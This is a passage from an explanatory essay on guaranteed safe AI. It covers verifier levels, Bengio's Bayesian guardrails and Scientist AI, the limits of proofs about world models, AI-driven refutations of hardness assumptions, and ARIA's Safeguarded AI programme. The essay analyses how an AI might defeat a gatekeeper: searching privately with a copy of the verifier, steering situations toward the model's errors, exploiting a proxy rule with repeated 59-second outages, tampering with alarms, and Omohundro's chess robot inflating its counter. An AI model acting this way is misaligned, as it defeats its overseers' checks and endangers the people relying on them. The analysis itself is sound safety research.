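The paper offers a definition of harm as a starting point for broader specifications. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and if a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes for the clinic have values from 0 to 1, the default is 0.8 and a blackout scores 0.3. If leaving the generator off causes a blackout that running it would have prevented, the AI has done harm. It hasn't done harm if a storm would have cut the cable and caused the blackout either way, or if it settles for 0.8 when a better plan would have reached 0.9. What counts as harm therefore depends heavily on who sets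 the default and at what level.

A specification must also be possible to satisfy completely, unlike an open-ended goal such as winning as many chess games as possible. If the designers of Omohundro's one-year chess machine had asked only for 99% certainty that it had played the champion, it would have had no reason to keep checking once it reached that level.

### Why verifiers need to reach level 8

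According to Dalrymple and colleagues, only verifiers at level 8 or above provide strong guarantees. Levels 1 to 5 consist of tests and increasingly clever automated searches for failures. When such a search finds nothing, nobody knows how much it has missed. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would eventually cover every input, but someone who stops it early doesn't know how much was left to check.

Level 8 adds a formula for the maximum probability of failure, given the checks done so far. Suppose a system can face a million equally likely situations, and the verifier has checked 990,000 of them without finding a failure. The probability of failure is then at most 1%. A level 7 verifier might run the same checks but could not supply that figure.

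At level 9, the verifier provides an upper bound, which may be zero, that is certain to hold relative to the world model. Level 10 requires a proof that people can follow, but according to the paper, level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people can trust a short proof checker instead.

The definition of GS AI is looser than this standard. It accepts converging estimates, so a system with a level 6 verifier can qualify as guaranteed safe, and the name alone is a poor guide to how strong the guarantee is.

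### What the check doesn't need to know

The calculation that rejected the four-hour plan used facts about the battery, the clouds and the residents, but none about the AI. The answer would still be 5.2% if the plan came from a neural network with a trillion weights, a spreadsheet or an AI trying to cause a blackout. The AI may have its own internal model of the grid, but the verifier doesn't use it.

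This independence is the framework's main way of dealing with deep learning, but it is complete only when the verifier checks a finished output, such as a plan. The framework also allows a verifier to approve a whole policy in advance, so the AI can act without a check each time. If the policy is a neural network, the verifier has to analyze its weights, which nobody yet knows how to do for large networks.

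The gatekeeper resembles older proposals to confine an AI, often called boxing. A box restricts the channels through which an AI can act. For example, the village could cut its AI off from the internet and let it send only the commands "on" and "off". The AI could then not email the residents, but it could still send the "off" command that causes the blackout. The gatekeeper, by contrast, examines what a command would do. Boxing and the gatekeeper work well together, because an AI with fewer channels has fewer effects for the world model to cover.

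Testing can miss problems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone can also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Even honestly reported test statistics can mislead. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but a car that averages exactly that rate still has a 37% chance of doing the same. The result may also stop applying if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive. A world model also depends on assumptions about other drivers, but these are explicit, so critics can dispute them and a monitor can check whether they still hold.

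### Bounding harm without knowing the right model

The village's engineers wrote a single world model, but an AI that learns from data may find many theories that fit the data, and nobody knows which is true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has worked on this problem since 2024.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one unknown member is right. If the committee averages the members' estimates of harm, the others may outweigh the member who is right. If it takes the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the true risk, but its estimate then depends entirely on the most anxious member.

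Their solution gives more weight to theories that the data support. Each theory has a posterior probability, which is proportional to its initial plausibility, or prior, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. Imagine three theories about a plan for the village:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Blackout probability under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy hours are independent | 60% | 1% |
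| Cloudy hours come in runs | 30% | 5% |
| The battery is failing | 10% | 40% |

The weighted average is 0.6% + 1.5% + 4%, or 6.1%. The cautious method picks the theory with the largest product of the two columns, which here is the failing battery. The guardrail, the component that blocks risky actions, therefore uses an estimate of 40%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the cautious estimate is never below the true risk. The result requires the true theory to be among the candidates and the observations to be independent draws from the same source. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a higher product of posterior and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

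Observations are rarely independent when an AI's own actions affect what it sees next, so the paper has another rule for that case. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept. In the table, an α of 0.2 keeps the first two theories and gives a harm estimate of 5%, while an α of 0.05 keeps all three and gives 40%.

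This bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ multiplied by the true theory's prior. If the prior is one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million for 95% confidence. The guardrail then has to consider extremely implausible theories, and one of them will probably predict disaster from almost any action.

An experiment with a simple game showed the same trade-off. A player took up to 25 turns, each time choosing one of ten arms on a slot machine, which exploded and killed the player if the reward was too high. The player had to work out which of 1,024 possible rules set the rewards. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the player often died. A 95% guarantee would have required an α below about 0.00005.

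A guardrail that used the plain average prevented all deaths when its threshold for harm was strict, but not when it was looser. Even a guardrail that knows the true rule is not enough if the threshold is too loose, because risk accumulates over repeated actions. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

A cautious guardrail is useful when an AI might tamper with the evidence. The theory that an alarm means harm has occurred and the theory that harm is whatever the alarm records predict the same data as long as the alarm works, so the evidence can't eliminate either. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to disable the alarm. Omohundro's chess robot had no such guardrail to stop it from increasing its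 counter without playing.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio proposed Scientist AI, an AI that explains the world without having goals in it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. In the proposal's fullest early statement, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the guardrail estimates the expected probability of harm across all plausible interpretations of its instructions. This is the weighted average, 6.1% in the table. An average is less likely to block everything, but it gives up the assurance of the cautious methods, because if the battery is failing, the true risk is 40% and the average understates it.

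With a guardrail of this kind, the network estimating harm might have goals of its own and underestimate harm to serve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this is unlikely. Their training data distinguish "X is true" from "somebody claimed X", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it, so the predictor may forecast the consequences of its answers but is not rewarded for steering them. One of the harms they want to exclude is escape from human oversight, for which they cite Omohundro.

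Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This rule allows larger increases in risk when the background risk is already high than when it is low. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. It releases an answer that raises the risk from 40% to 50%, which adds only 0.41, although the increase is a hundred times as large in percentage points.

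Many acceptable answers can also combine into an unacceptable result. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a predictor dangerous if its whole course of guarded use would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a second threshold. Their main theorem is:

Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Possible predictors are grouped by their training error, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. *C* is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

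Nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the result depends on the arguments that both are small. The argument for *R* uses the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

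The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper presents the figure only as an illustration. The figure would be far too low if the errors had a common cause. For example, a predictor that had learned to treat flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies without any plan to hurt anyone. Testers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of error, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

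The 2024 bounds limit the risk of an action, assuming that a computer can calculate the posterior probabilities. The 2026 theorem instead concerns whether training will produce a predictor that departs from those probabilities in a dangerous way. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it offers no protection against hazards that don't show up in the data. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

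Scientist AI also has less of the separation between components that makes the village's system easy to audit. A single trained predictor supplies the world model, interprets the description of harm and estimates the risk, so one error can affect all three. The claims about the predictor's accuracy hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation, so Scientist AI is closer to level 6 or 7 on the verifier scale than to level 8.

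Scientist AI is still in development. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's main components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, the system will first be used to monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions whose estimated risk is too high. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

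## Whether a proof about a model protects anyone in the world

A proof that an AI system is safe applies to a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, so it protects people only as far as the model is accurate. Omohundro therefore warned in 2013 that a system with a reason to escape would look for errors in the model. He added that cryptographers already knew this problem, because they have to watch for security holes that their formal models miss.

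### What the model leaves out

Suppose engineers have proved that a login program grants access exactly when the password entered matches the one on file. The program compares the two letter by letter and stops at the first difference, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. If the password is eight lower-case letters and the program allows unlimited attempts, a thief who can measure the difference in time can find each letter in turn with at most 26 attempts, and the whole password with at most 208 instead of up to 209 billion.

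The proof is still correct, but its model covers only what the program accepts and rejects, not how long it takes to respond. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel. They can close this one by making the program compare all eight letters every time, and they can prove that its running time doesn't depend on the password. But a proof rules out only the leaks that somebody has thought to include in its model, and the processor also draws power, gives off heat and leaves traces in its cache. The attack that Omohundro cited recovered a key from such cache traces.

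Proofs about software also assume that a number in memory stays the same until a program changes it. But cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in memory, and attackers can flip them deliberately. In the Rowhammer technique, which researchers described in 2014, a program reads the same row of memory cells so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows, including rows the program has no permission to change. Omohundro had already predicted in 2013 that hostile systems would try to change the probabilities of physical errors, for example by pushing a machine out of thermodynamic equilibrium.

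### The error bound

Dalrymple and colleagues put the gap between model and world into numbers in a footnote. Suppose that a safety specification covers *n* steps, and that at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε. If someone has proved that a system meets the specification relative to the model, it will meet it in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at one in a million and one step per second, the bound falls as follows:

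| Steps | Time | Probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | just under 3 hours | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 0.90 |
| 1 million | 12 days | 0.37 |
| 10 million | 4 months | 0.00005 |

These are minimum values. The figure of 0.37 means that the proof guarantees little after 12 days. Disaster may still be unlikely in that time, because many errors in a model do no harm. If the solar panels in the village grid supply 9.9 kWh instead of 10, the clinic will probably keep its power. To keep the bound at 0.99 for a million steps, ε would have to be about one in 100 million.

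Someone also has to estimate ε, which can't be done by proof. The engineers could run the model alongside the real grid and count its mistakes. If it makes none in three million steps, they can be about 95% confident that ε is below one in a million. To be as confident that ε is below one in 100 million, they would need 300 million steps without a mistake, which would take nine and a half years at one step per second.

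So the guarantee depends on testing, although guaranteed safe AI was meant to avoid relying on tests. Testing a model of a battery and some solar panels still has advantages over testing an AI. The model can't recognize a test and change its behavior, and the engineers' results apply to any AI that later runs the grid.

### When the AI chooses the situation

An adversary can raise ε, the chance of an error per step. Suppose the village's battery model is wrong only when the battery is nearly empty, the evening is cold and somebody plugs in the car, all in the same minute. By chance, this might happen once in a million minutes. But an AI that controls the generator could run the battery down on a cold evening and wait for somebody to plug in the car. If that raises ε to one in 1,000, the bound for 10,000 steps drops from 0.99 to 0.00005.

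The value of ε in the formula therefore has to hold for everything the AI might do, including things nobody has seen it do. Records of ordinary operation can't establish that, however long they are.

The same problem affects the gatekeeper. Suppose errors in the world model let one in 1,000 unsafe plans through. An AI that submits different unsafe plans until one passes has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. If the gatekeeper hands control to the backup after ten rejections, the chance falls to about 1%. But this limit doesn't help if the AI has its own copy of the verifier and the world model, because it can search in private and submit only the plan that works. Publishing the world model lets outsiders audit it, which is one of the framework's attractions, but also gives an adversary a copy.

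Engineers can protect a proof against this by assigning probabilities only to things the AI can't influence. In the village, they gave the clouds a probability but required each plan to work whatever the residents did. Even if the residents conspired with the AI to charge the car at the worst possible times, the risk of the three-hour plan would still be 0.1%. The guarantee fails only if the AI finds something missing from the list or can affect something the engineers treated as chance.

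### The world is too complex

In software engineering, a proof usually covers only the program. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor was defective. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating the software risk would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

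Guaranteed safe AI is supposed to go further by modelling the AI's surroundings too. Dickson doubts that this is possible for the threats that matter most. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell much simpler than a human one. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly says such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

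One reader of Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a much stronger claim than the one Tegmark and Omohundro made. They had proposed machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and checking an order against a list doesn't require a simulated body. This is a good answer for viruses on the list, but it doesn't cover a virus that nobody has seen before, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk of harmful use in general. Their definition accepts a bound on the probability of failure as well as a failure rate of zero, though Dickson assumes that they mostly want zero.

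Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Second, any other way of making AI safe also depends on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI can take over only if the world is predictable enough for it to carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case people should be able to model the world well enough too.

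The last reply is less convincing than the other two. An attacker needs to predict only the parts of the world that its plan touches, and can choose a plan that avoids the unpredictable parts, while a verifier has to cover every plan the attacker might choose. The AI's knowledge may also exist only in its weights, where no auditor can read it.

In the comments on the LessWrong post, Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models based on that account. Another participant answered that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict in detail how it freezes under pressure. Physicists get from one level of description to the next using measurements and approximations that suit a particular problem, and a proof would have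 to justify each of those steps.

Omohundro's better argument was that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. This can make a proof much simpler. The village's backup generator, for example, is so much more powerful than necessary that its proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the weather.

This works for a generator or a login program, but it doesn't show that an AI's actions will be harmless. A commenter who strongly supports proof-carrying code gave the example of a buggy database server somewhere on the internet. Engineers can hope to prove that their own program resists attack. But to prove that it never accidentally crashes that server with a harmless-looking series of requests, they would need a description of the server and of everything else the program might affect.

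When someone asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he replied that his focus was on protecting infrastructure against attack by AI. The complexity objection is much weaker against this kind of hardening, which is one of his two remedies, but hardening protects only the infrastructure people have hardened. The questioner pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI was a potentially huge problem and thought the risk would be highest before all AI systems ran on proven infrastructure.

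### Nobody knows the initial conditions

Even a perfect model needs data about its starting state. Dickson's example is a map of a fragment of a human brain, which scientists at Google completed in 2024. The map covers about a millionth of the brain and takes up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take about a million times as much storage. He notes that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss initial conditions only in a footnote. They write there that engineers must infer these conditions from data and allow cautiously for what they don't know.

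In the village example, this caution leads the gatekeeper to reject the three-hour plan, which it would have accepted with a perfect gauge. The engineers assumed that the battery held exactly 50 kWh. If the gauge can be wrong by 2 kWh, the verifier has to assume 48. Charging the car under this plan can use 30 kWh, which leaves 18. Two cloudy hours use 20 kWh, so they are now enough to cause a blackout. The chance of at least two cloudy hours in three is 2.8%, which is above the 1% limit. A two-hour plan still passes because it uses at most 40 kWh.

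The village gets a valid guarantee and burns a little more diesel. For a new drug in a human body, the starting state may be so uncertain that some of the possibilities lead to harm whatever the drug is. The method would still be sound, but it would be useless because the verifier would reject every drug.

### Harm resists definition

Dickson also asks how a verifier could tell whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation. Nobody knows in advance whether the person who receives the answer will post it, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds the model should include. Defining misinformation is just as difficult, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people badly when presented out of context.

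Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. One argument is that even simplified versions of "semantic self-verification", in which a system checks the meaning of its own output, are NP-complete. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Verifying a neural network is also NP-complete, yet tools such as ReluVal often succeed on small networks. Misleading photographs pose a different problem, which even unlimited computing power would not solve, because nobody can write down the property to check.

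The usual reply is to specify something narrower, such as a pressure limit at a chemical plant or a rule about credentials at a bank, which doesn't require a theory of harm. A proof of this kind wouldn't show that the AI as a whole is safe, but it may still be worth having because it would show that one particular disaster won't happen.

### A proxy fails under optimisation

A narrow rule usually stands in for something else that people care about, and an AI with a goal of its own may satisfy the rule without protecting what they care about. Suppose the village defines a blackout as any interruption longer than a minute. This looks sensible because shorter interruptions have been rare and harmless in all its past records. But the AI, whose task is to save diesel, finds that it can cut off the power for 59 seconds, restore it for one second and repeat this all night. The plan saves a lot of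 fuel. The world model predicts its effects correctly, and the verifier correctly proves that there is no blackout, but the clinic's equipment doesn't work.

This failure can happen even if the AI isn't hostile and the model has no errors. An AI that searches hard for savings will tend to end up at the edge of what the specification allows, where the specification is most likely to differ from what people meant.

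Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the AI can satisfy completely, so that it earns no reward for going further. This removes the incentive to go to extremes on the safety rule, but in this example that incentive comes from the task. The village could remove it by capping the reward for fuel savings at, say, 20 litres a night. Once an ordinary plan reached the cap, the AI would gain nothing from a more extreme one.

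Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications together. The village could add a second rule limiting the total length of interruptions in a night, and a third requiring the clinic's refrigerators to stay cold. A bad plan would then be accepted only if it satisfied all three. This is more robust than any single rule, provided the people who wrote the rules didn't all forget the same thing.

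### Proofs cost too much

Dickson argued that if proofs about drones or DNA synthesisers were practical, they would already exist, because they would be worth so much money. Omohundro accepted that the rare use of formal methods was some evidence that they were difficult. He replied that people could already do such work but found it laborious, so they attempted it only when the stakes were high, and that AI would soon make it easy. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026.

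Events have supported Omohundro on this point. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and checking them. He had not imagined that AI would be finding the proofs itself in less than five years.

However, Dickson had already granted that AI would help prove theorems. He claimed that the harder work comes earlier, in building the model and writing the specification, and that AI would not transform this work until it was far beyond human level. Success in pure mathematics doesn't test that claim, because a mathematical problem is already stated exactly and doesn't require measuring the physical world. Making proofs easier to produce helps most where people already have good models, as they do for software. For that reason, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI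 to write verified software but denies that this is a substitute for work on AI safety. He argues that anyone who built only verified tools would be unable to compete with developers of general AI.

### Proof, physical law and secret codes

The buyer of a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof of safety also has to know that the machine they received is the one the proof describes. Dickson points out that checking this could mean taking the machine apart, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. He concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

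Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that identifies itself. Each machine holds a secret key, uses it to sign messages, and erases it if a sensor detects tampering. An inspector can then check the signature remotely. This replaces most of the inspections but adds a cryptographic assumption that nobody can forge the signature without the key.

Omohundro listed mathematics, physics and cryptography as limits on even a superintelligence, but they are not equally firm. A theorem follows from its axioms however intelligent the AI is, although the axioms may describe the world badly. Physicists might revise their statement of a law of nature, but an AI can't break the law itself. Most cryptography depends on a conjecture that some problem takes too long to solve, and a clever enough attacker could refute that conjecture by finding a faster method.

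A few codes don't need such a conjecture. In a one-time pad, the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key. An eavesdropper without the key can learn only the message's length, because the coded text fits every message of that length equally well. But both sides must already share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send. That is impractical for most uses, so banks, browsers and chips rely on codes that depend on conjectures.

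### A hardness assumption that failed

In October 2026 an AI refuted one of the best-known conjectures about hard problems. The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables can all hold at once. A typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". Trying every combination of values takes 2^*n* attempts.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It holds that there is a constant *c* above zero such that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps. If *c* were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would at least double this minimum. Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), describes how OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with a method whose running time is, apart from smaller factors:

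2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*), for some constant *C*

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can work. OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, Anthropic published its own refutation, and other researchers soon posted simpler ones.

But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when *n* is 65,536, one half when *n* is 2^256, and one sixteenth when *n* is 2^65,536. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's settings, that the method tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

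Researchers had never been certain of such conjectures. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. The conjecture stood for another ten years. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), his co-blogger Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why people believe that other famous problems are hard. For each problem, one reason he gave was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm. He called this worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". Such failures are weaker evidence now that AI can try approaches that people missed.

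### What the refutation means for cryptography

The refutation did not break any code. Fortnow points out that the method gives nothing new for many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. This also protects codes. Engineers can write the search for a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but the intermediate steps of the encryption require extra variables. With 10,000 variables in all and *C* equal to 1, the new method beats trying all 2^128 keys only if the fraction is below 0.0128. At that size, the fraction is still about 1.

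The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, and conclusions that researchers derived from ETH may still be true for other reasons. Fortnow expects that the new method will never beat the programs people already use to solve such puzzles in practice.

The ideas behind it did reach cryptography within days. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo) reports that researchers in Bochum released a method at the end of October for solving the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic. The time the method needs grows more slowly than exponentially with key length. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the cryptographer's direction, extends the technique to some lattice problems, if the theorem it borrows is right.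 Codes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are leading candidates to resist quantum computers. The paper states that it does not claim a practical attack.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate result on lattices, a quantum algorithm that an AI had found. Just before its release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that problems behind some of the main post-quantum codes could no longer be considered hard for a quantum computer. After reading the paper, he added in an update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the computation required also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank. The effect on real codes may therefore depend on whether someone can reduce that growth. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gives an advantage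 only for lattices far larger than those in use.

The security of elliptic curves is less clear. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) quotes a US National Security Agency notice about "recent discoveries" that affect the security of some systems now in use, and thinks it refers to elliptic curves. On 5 December, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) still described attacks on 256-bit curves as rumours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI have joined the agency in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography.

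All this weakens Omohundro's argument that a long enough key would defeat even a computer the size of the universe. The argument is based on the number of steps needed to try every key, so it fails if there is a shortcut. Against a method like the one from Bochum, a longer key still helps, but each extra bit adds less to the attacker's work than it used to.

If a login system relies on cryptography, a proof that nobody can log in without valid credentials shows only that nobody can do so without either the credentials or a fast solution to some mathematical problem. A proof checker will still accept the proof after somebody finds such a solution, even though the login may no longer be secure.

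The sensible response is to plan for such failures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, recommends combining codes based on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two codes each had an independent 10% chance of failing within a decade, the chance of losing both would be 1%. But the failures may not be independent, since in the autumn of 2026 one line of research led to new methods against both elliptic curves and, conditionally, some lattice codes within a month.

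The group also recommends building systems that let engineers quickly replace one code with another, which is fairly easy in a web browser but much harder in a chip. If somebody learned to forge the tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips need, a chip with the old code built in would keep running for anyone with forged tokens. The proof that the chip stops without valid tokens would still pass the checker.

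## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: from gatekeeper to resilience

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to finding out whether anyone can build the kind of system that the 2024 framework describes. David Dalrymple designed the programme, Safeguarded AI, and ran it until early 2026. It began as a plan to put gatekeepers between powerful AI and the world, but by the end of 2026 its newest projects were using AI to harden software.

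### The 2024 plan

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed building the gatekeeper largely from the AI models it would control. Some copies of a leading model would help experts write a world model and a specification that people could audit. Others would search for a proof that a system's risk stays below a set limit, and a formally verified checker would confirm the proof. Another copy would be trained further until it became a network simple enough to verify, and only that network would run the power grid or the supply chain.

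ARIA divided the work into three technical areas (TAs), and each had to answer an objection that Dalrymple expected from sceptics:

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, with a proof checker attached |
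| TA2, machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification could never compete with ordinary AI | A trained controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation and has a proven bound on its risk |
| TA3, applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that runs one in production |

Dalrymple limited the applications to problems that scientists already understood and could measure, and whose outcomes did not depend on small differences in the starting conditions. Balancing an electricity grid qualifies, but predicting what a new virus does to the human body doesn't. These criteria exclude the problems where the objections to modelling the world are strongest, so success on a grid would not have shown that the method works for biology.

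The machine-learning area was to receive £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, and the whole sum would go to one institution with strict security. Work on the tools would be public, but the training methods would stay secret because methods for making AI meet any specification would also help people with harmful ones.

### Why rivals might accept gatekeepers

A working gatekeeper reduces the risk from powerful AI only if the companies and governments that build such AI agree to use it. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would produce a scientific consensus that changed what it was rational for rivals to do. He modelled their choice as a game between two players, who each either limit themselves to AI with safety guarantees or race ahead without them.

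The limits last *T* years, until guaranteed systems have made the world resilient enough to withstand rogue AI. During those years a player earns only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would bring in, and afterwards it earns the full amount. If γ is the annual discount factor, which makes later income worth less than income today, the player keeps this share of the total value:

α = α₀ × (1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T*

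Dalrymple based γ on the US interest rate at the time, 5.33%. With limits that last ten years and an α₀ of 16.9%, a player keeps about 66% of the value.

To see whether 66% is enough, suppose that racing has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both players with nothing. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that the loser of a race gets nothing and that guaranteed AI never causes a disaster. A player who races against a restrained rival will almost certainly win, so it can expect about 50%. If both race, each can expect 25%. Dalrymple's three scenarios then come out as follows:

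| Scenario | Years of limits | Value earned meanwhile | Share kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Both players prefer a race |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Restraint pays if the rival is restrained too |
| What would actually be true by then | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Restraint pays if the rival is restrained too |

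Between 25% and 50%, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from mutual restraint but each would gain more by breaking it. Above 50%, they are in a stag hunt. Neither has a reason to break a mutual agreement, but a player who holds back alone still loses the race. Each therefore needs to be confident that the other will hold back, which is why Dalrymple wanted a global consensus and not just a good product.

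The result depends on how likely the players think disaster is. If they put the chance at 20%, racing against a restrained rival is worth 80%, so an offer of 66% no longer deters anyone. Dalrymple included a chart showing the same kind of shift. A demonstration on a power grid could persuade people that guaranteed AI is closer and more profitable than they had thought, but they wouldn't learn from it how dangerous the alternative is.

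### Two cancellations and a new director

The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a first phase for the machine-learning area, in which up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals, but ARIA never chose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the skills the £18 million was supposed to pay for, and that he would probably reject every proposal. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA stopped the process shortly before applications closed and moved the money to the tools.

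For software, this bet looks good so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But the cancelled area also covered methods for training controllers that a verifier can check. A model's ability to prove things about programs doesn't make neural networks easier to verify, so general models may not replace that work by default.

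In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems such as grids. The reason, according to the main page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is that the programme had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and by 2026 ARIA considered this assumption false. Under the original assumption, a hospital, for example, would have received a schedule with a proof attached instead of chat access to the model that produced it. If anyone can use a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use it.

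That spring, Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start, and became its technical advisor. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), such handovers are deliberate, and directors typically serve three years so that they decide quickly and drop what isn't working. An October 2026 copy of the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed Ammann as Programme Director, but by December the team list had nobody in that post.

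### The May 2026 thesis

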